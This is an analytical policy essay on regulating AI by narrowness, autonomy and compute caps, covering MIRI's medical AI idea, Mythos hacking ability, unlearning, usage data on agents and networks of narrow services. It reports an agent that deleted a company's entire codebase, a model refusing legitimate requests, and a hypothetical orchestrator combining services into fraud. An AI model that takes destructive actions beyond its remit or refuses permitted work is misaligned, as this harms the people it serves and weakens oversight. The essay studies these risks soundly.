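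Aguirre concedes part of this in a footnote to Keep The Future Human. He writes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, and that people could probably turn a very capable general system into an autonomous one. He suggests training models that have little ability to plan, or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

Strong demand is good evidence that companies won't hold back voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that a law would fail, since governments already keep unapproved drugs and aircraft off the market. But a country that bans a drug doesn't usually have to worry that a rival will gain power by making it, so Aguirre wants the United States and China to agree on the caps first.

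He would enforce the caps through hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Chips could be designed to run only with a regularly renewed licence, or to connect only to approved chips. The time a chip takes to answer a signed message could also show roughly where it is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres from the sender.

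Better algorithms would weaken the caps over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at that rate, then five years from now 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes almost 10²⁹ today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, which would extend the controls to more and more ordinary computers.

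### The narrow medical AI that Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine

Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop much more than Aguirre would. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* explains what they might try if someone forced them to extract benefits from narrow AI.

A weak AI would first read medical papers and rewrite the facts in a special-purpose language, leaving out anything about programming, how people think or the wider world. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone. They would have unlimited time, and would abandon the project at the first sign of danger instead of training the model until the sign disappeared. MIRI thinks such a system might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any sign of danger appeared.

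Even so, MIRI describes the project as "merely extremely dangerous" and would prefer that nobody try it. MIRI trusts fewer than about ten people to run the project, and doesn't think governments should take its word about who those people are. MIRI also expects the system to become less narrow as it improves, because medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world," and an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually have to reason about that world.

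Existing biology models offer little support for that last prediction. AlphaFold's successors have become much better at modeling proteins without, as far as anyone has reported, learning about people or computers. But MIRI is describing a system that could do a medical researcher's thinking, which requires far more than predicting structures. The argument is more plausible for such a system, which is also the kind that would be worth the most.

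### Misuse of narrow systems

Narrowness does less to prevent deliberate misuse. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, about a model their company used to design medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but as an exercise they had it search for them instead. Within hours it proposed thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. They made none of them. The predictions could be wrong, and someone would still have to produce a molecule to use it as a weapon. But the model had a dangerous use even though it was narrow and had little autonomy.

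*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), raises a similar concern about tools for developing vaccines. A model that predicts how deadly a new virus will be can help people prepare for it, but it could also help someone design a worse one. NTI therefore wants developers to control who can use such tools and to oversee their use. Aguirre himself says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

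Limits on computation are poor protection against this danger. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggests that regulators initially focus on biological models that meet conditions such as being trained with very large amounts of computation, for example 10²⁶ operations. *Keep The Future Human* estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as training GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model could use 500,000 times less computation than the example threshold and still lead its field, so regulators would have to assess what biological models can do.

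Banning general models could still reduce misuse of narrow ones. Claude's protein-design project showed that a general model can run specialist tools for someone who doesn't know how to use them. Without such help, far fewer people could misuse the tools, though trained specialists still could.

### Mythos and the overlap between programming and hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Casper and colleagues report that new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000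 percent.

A narrower Mythos would not necessarily have been safer. Its hacking ability depends on understanding code, so a model that could only program might hack just as well. Finding a security flaw means noticing that a program allows something its author didn't intend, which is also part of ordinary debugging. A developer who removed that ability would probably make the model a worse programmer.

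Turning a flaw into a working attack is easier to separate from everyday programming, and it is where Epoch AI found the clearest jump. Most programmers never need to do it, although security teams sometimes do it to check whether a flaw is serious. If developers could reliably remove only that skill, most customers might lose little.

Developers can't yet reliably keep dangerous skills out of general models. One method, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose a skill. Casper and colleagues say that this makes models safer but less useful for some legitimate purposes, and that even the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of training designed to restore the skill. In biology, leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. One study found that this made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological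 hazards later as methods applied after training did. Nobody knows how well filtering works in other fields, such as cybersecurity, where a model that has learned to reason about code might work out attacks without having read about them.

Anthropic instead limited what most customers could ask. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This approach keeps the skill available to customers who need it, but some of Fable's early customers complained that it refused legitimate requests. The approach also works only while the developer controls access. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and expect hacking ability like Mythos's to spread, in some cases through models without effective safeguards.

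MIRI lists programming first among the subjects likely to make an AI dangerous sooner, ahead of computer science, AI research and human psychology. Engineering teams also spend the most on AI in Ramp's data, so a rule that kept AI away from programming would remove much of today's market.

### How much autonomy businesses use

Giving up autonomy might cost less than giving up programming. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), Ramp economist Kharazian looks at which days businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about 14 percent of a week's tokens. Sunday's share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

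OpenRouter classed 79 percent of its November tokens as agentic, which seems to contradict this. It scores each customer's access key on seven signals, including how often the model uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, with a typical gap of 8.5 seconds between requests, while human keys averaged 6 turns, with a typical gap of 47 seconds. OpenRouter notes that a person could be closely supervising the requests made with a key it classes as agentic.

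OpenRouter and Ramp measure different things and have different customers. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug on a Tuesday morning. The agent makes 112 requests over about 16 minutes, and the programmer then checks the result. OpenRouter would probably class that work as agentic, while in Ramp's data it would be ordinary weekday use.

Agents' share of tokens also overstates their share of OpenRouter's business, because agents reread so much text. In November, agentic keys accounted for 21 percent of requests and 54 percent of spending.

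Ramp's data can't show how closely people supervise the work either. A reader of Kharazian's post points out that customers mostly send questions on weekdays, so even a support agent that worked without supervision would have less to do on Sundays. The falling Sunday share could also mean that AI has spread from enthusiasts who work at weekends to colleagues who don't. As a better test, the reader suggests recording who started each job and who acted on the result.

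The economic loss from limiting autonomy depends on how often a person has to step in. If the programmer had to approve each of the 112 requests and took 30 seconds each time, approvals would add 56 minutes to a 16-minute job. Checking only the finished work might take five minutes. Requiring a person to start each job and check the result would therefore probably disrupt little current business, but requiring approval of every step would destroy much of the value of agents.

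Aguirre's definition of a passive system is much stricter than either rule. It covers only systems that could do little complex work without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. An agent that can work alone for a day would not count as passive even if its owner never let it work alone, so the supervision Ramp describes would not exempt it. A weaker safeguard would be to confine agents to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where they can do less damage. Casper and colleagues cite an incident in July 2025 in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

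### Joining narrow services together

Combining many narrow services can produce a general system. Keep The Future Human cites Drexler's work on AI services and supports this approach because people could inspect the parts and follow the messages between them. None of the parts would be close to AGI, though the whole would be highly general and highly capable. Belova and colleagues likewise present their network of specialists as another way to reach the breadth people expect from AGI.

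Such a network would have two of Aguirre's properties, and an orchestrator that acted without supervision would add the third. Suppose one service finds weaknesses in companies' computers, another writes messages to their staff, and a third moves money. Each could have a legitimate use, but an orchestrator could combine them to commit a large fraud. Casper and colleagues warn that individually safe requests can be unsafe in combination.

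The network gives people more places to intervene. A bank could require a person's approval whenever the third service moved money, a rule that would be harder to enforce inside a single model. But that protection would last only while the services communicated in language people could read and the owner kept the checks in place. Both slow the system down, so competition would pressure the owner to drop them.

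A regulator would therefore have to license the whole network as well as its parts. Aguirre's rules for counting computation already treat the network as a whole, adding up every model that contributes to an answer. A thousand services each running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would together reach his cap of 10²⁰. The cap would cover very large networks, but the fraud could be committed with a much smaller one.

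### Telling narrow systems from general ones

Regulators would also need a workable definition of "narrow". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two approaches. A 2023 approach divides systems into narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised that division in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Five levels describe real systems better, but a law that exempts narrow systems would still need a cutoff, and companies would have a strong incentive to build products that only just qualify for the exemption.

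Aguirre calls a system narrow if its developers designed and trained it specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. AlphaFold clearly qualifies, and Meta's advertising models probably do despite their size. Fin's Apex is harder to classify because it began as a general model and may still be able to do much besides customer support. Waymo's car can only drive, but testing its Gemini-based component separately might reveal a much broader model.

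A regulator could test a system on tasks outside its declared field, then test it again after a small amount of extra training. The second test matters because Michaud and colleagues found that a little training could often restore a skill they had pruned from a small network. Many specialised language models would probably fail by doing well on the outside tasks, while systems trained from scratch on proteins or weather would pass easily. A strict test would therefore exclude most of the specialised models that businesses now buy, while a lenient one would let companies sell general models as narrow ones after minor changes.

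Counting computation doesn't avoid the problem. Under Aguirre's rules, the computation used to train a large model also counts toward any small model distilled from it. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it would exceed the limit for his small-system exemption, which is at most 10²⁶ operations. Its developer would instead have to prove that it was narrow, weak or passive.

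General models that people have already downloaded are the hardest to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accepts that governments can't stop people from using them. It would instead ban training any existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning would remain legal. For example, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/24,000 of the limit.

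Such a low limit would be much harder to enforce than Aguirre's cap. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could perform 10²³ operations in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small groups of chips. Reaching 10²⁷ operations within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.
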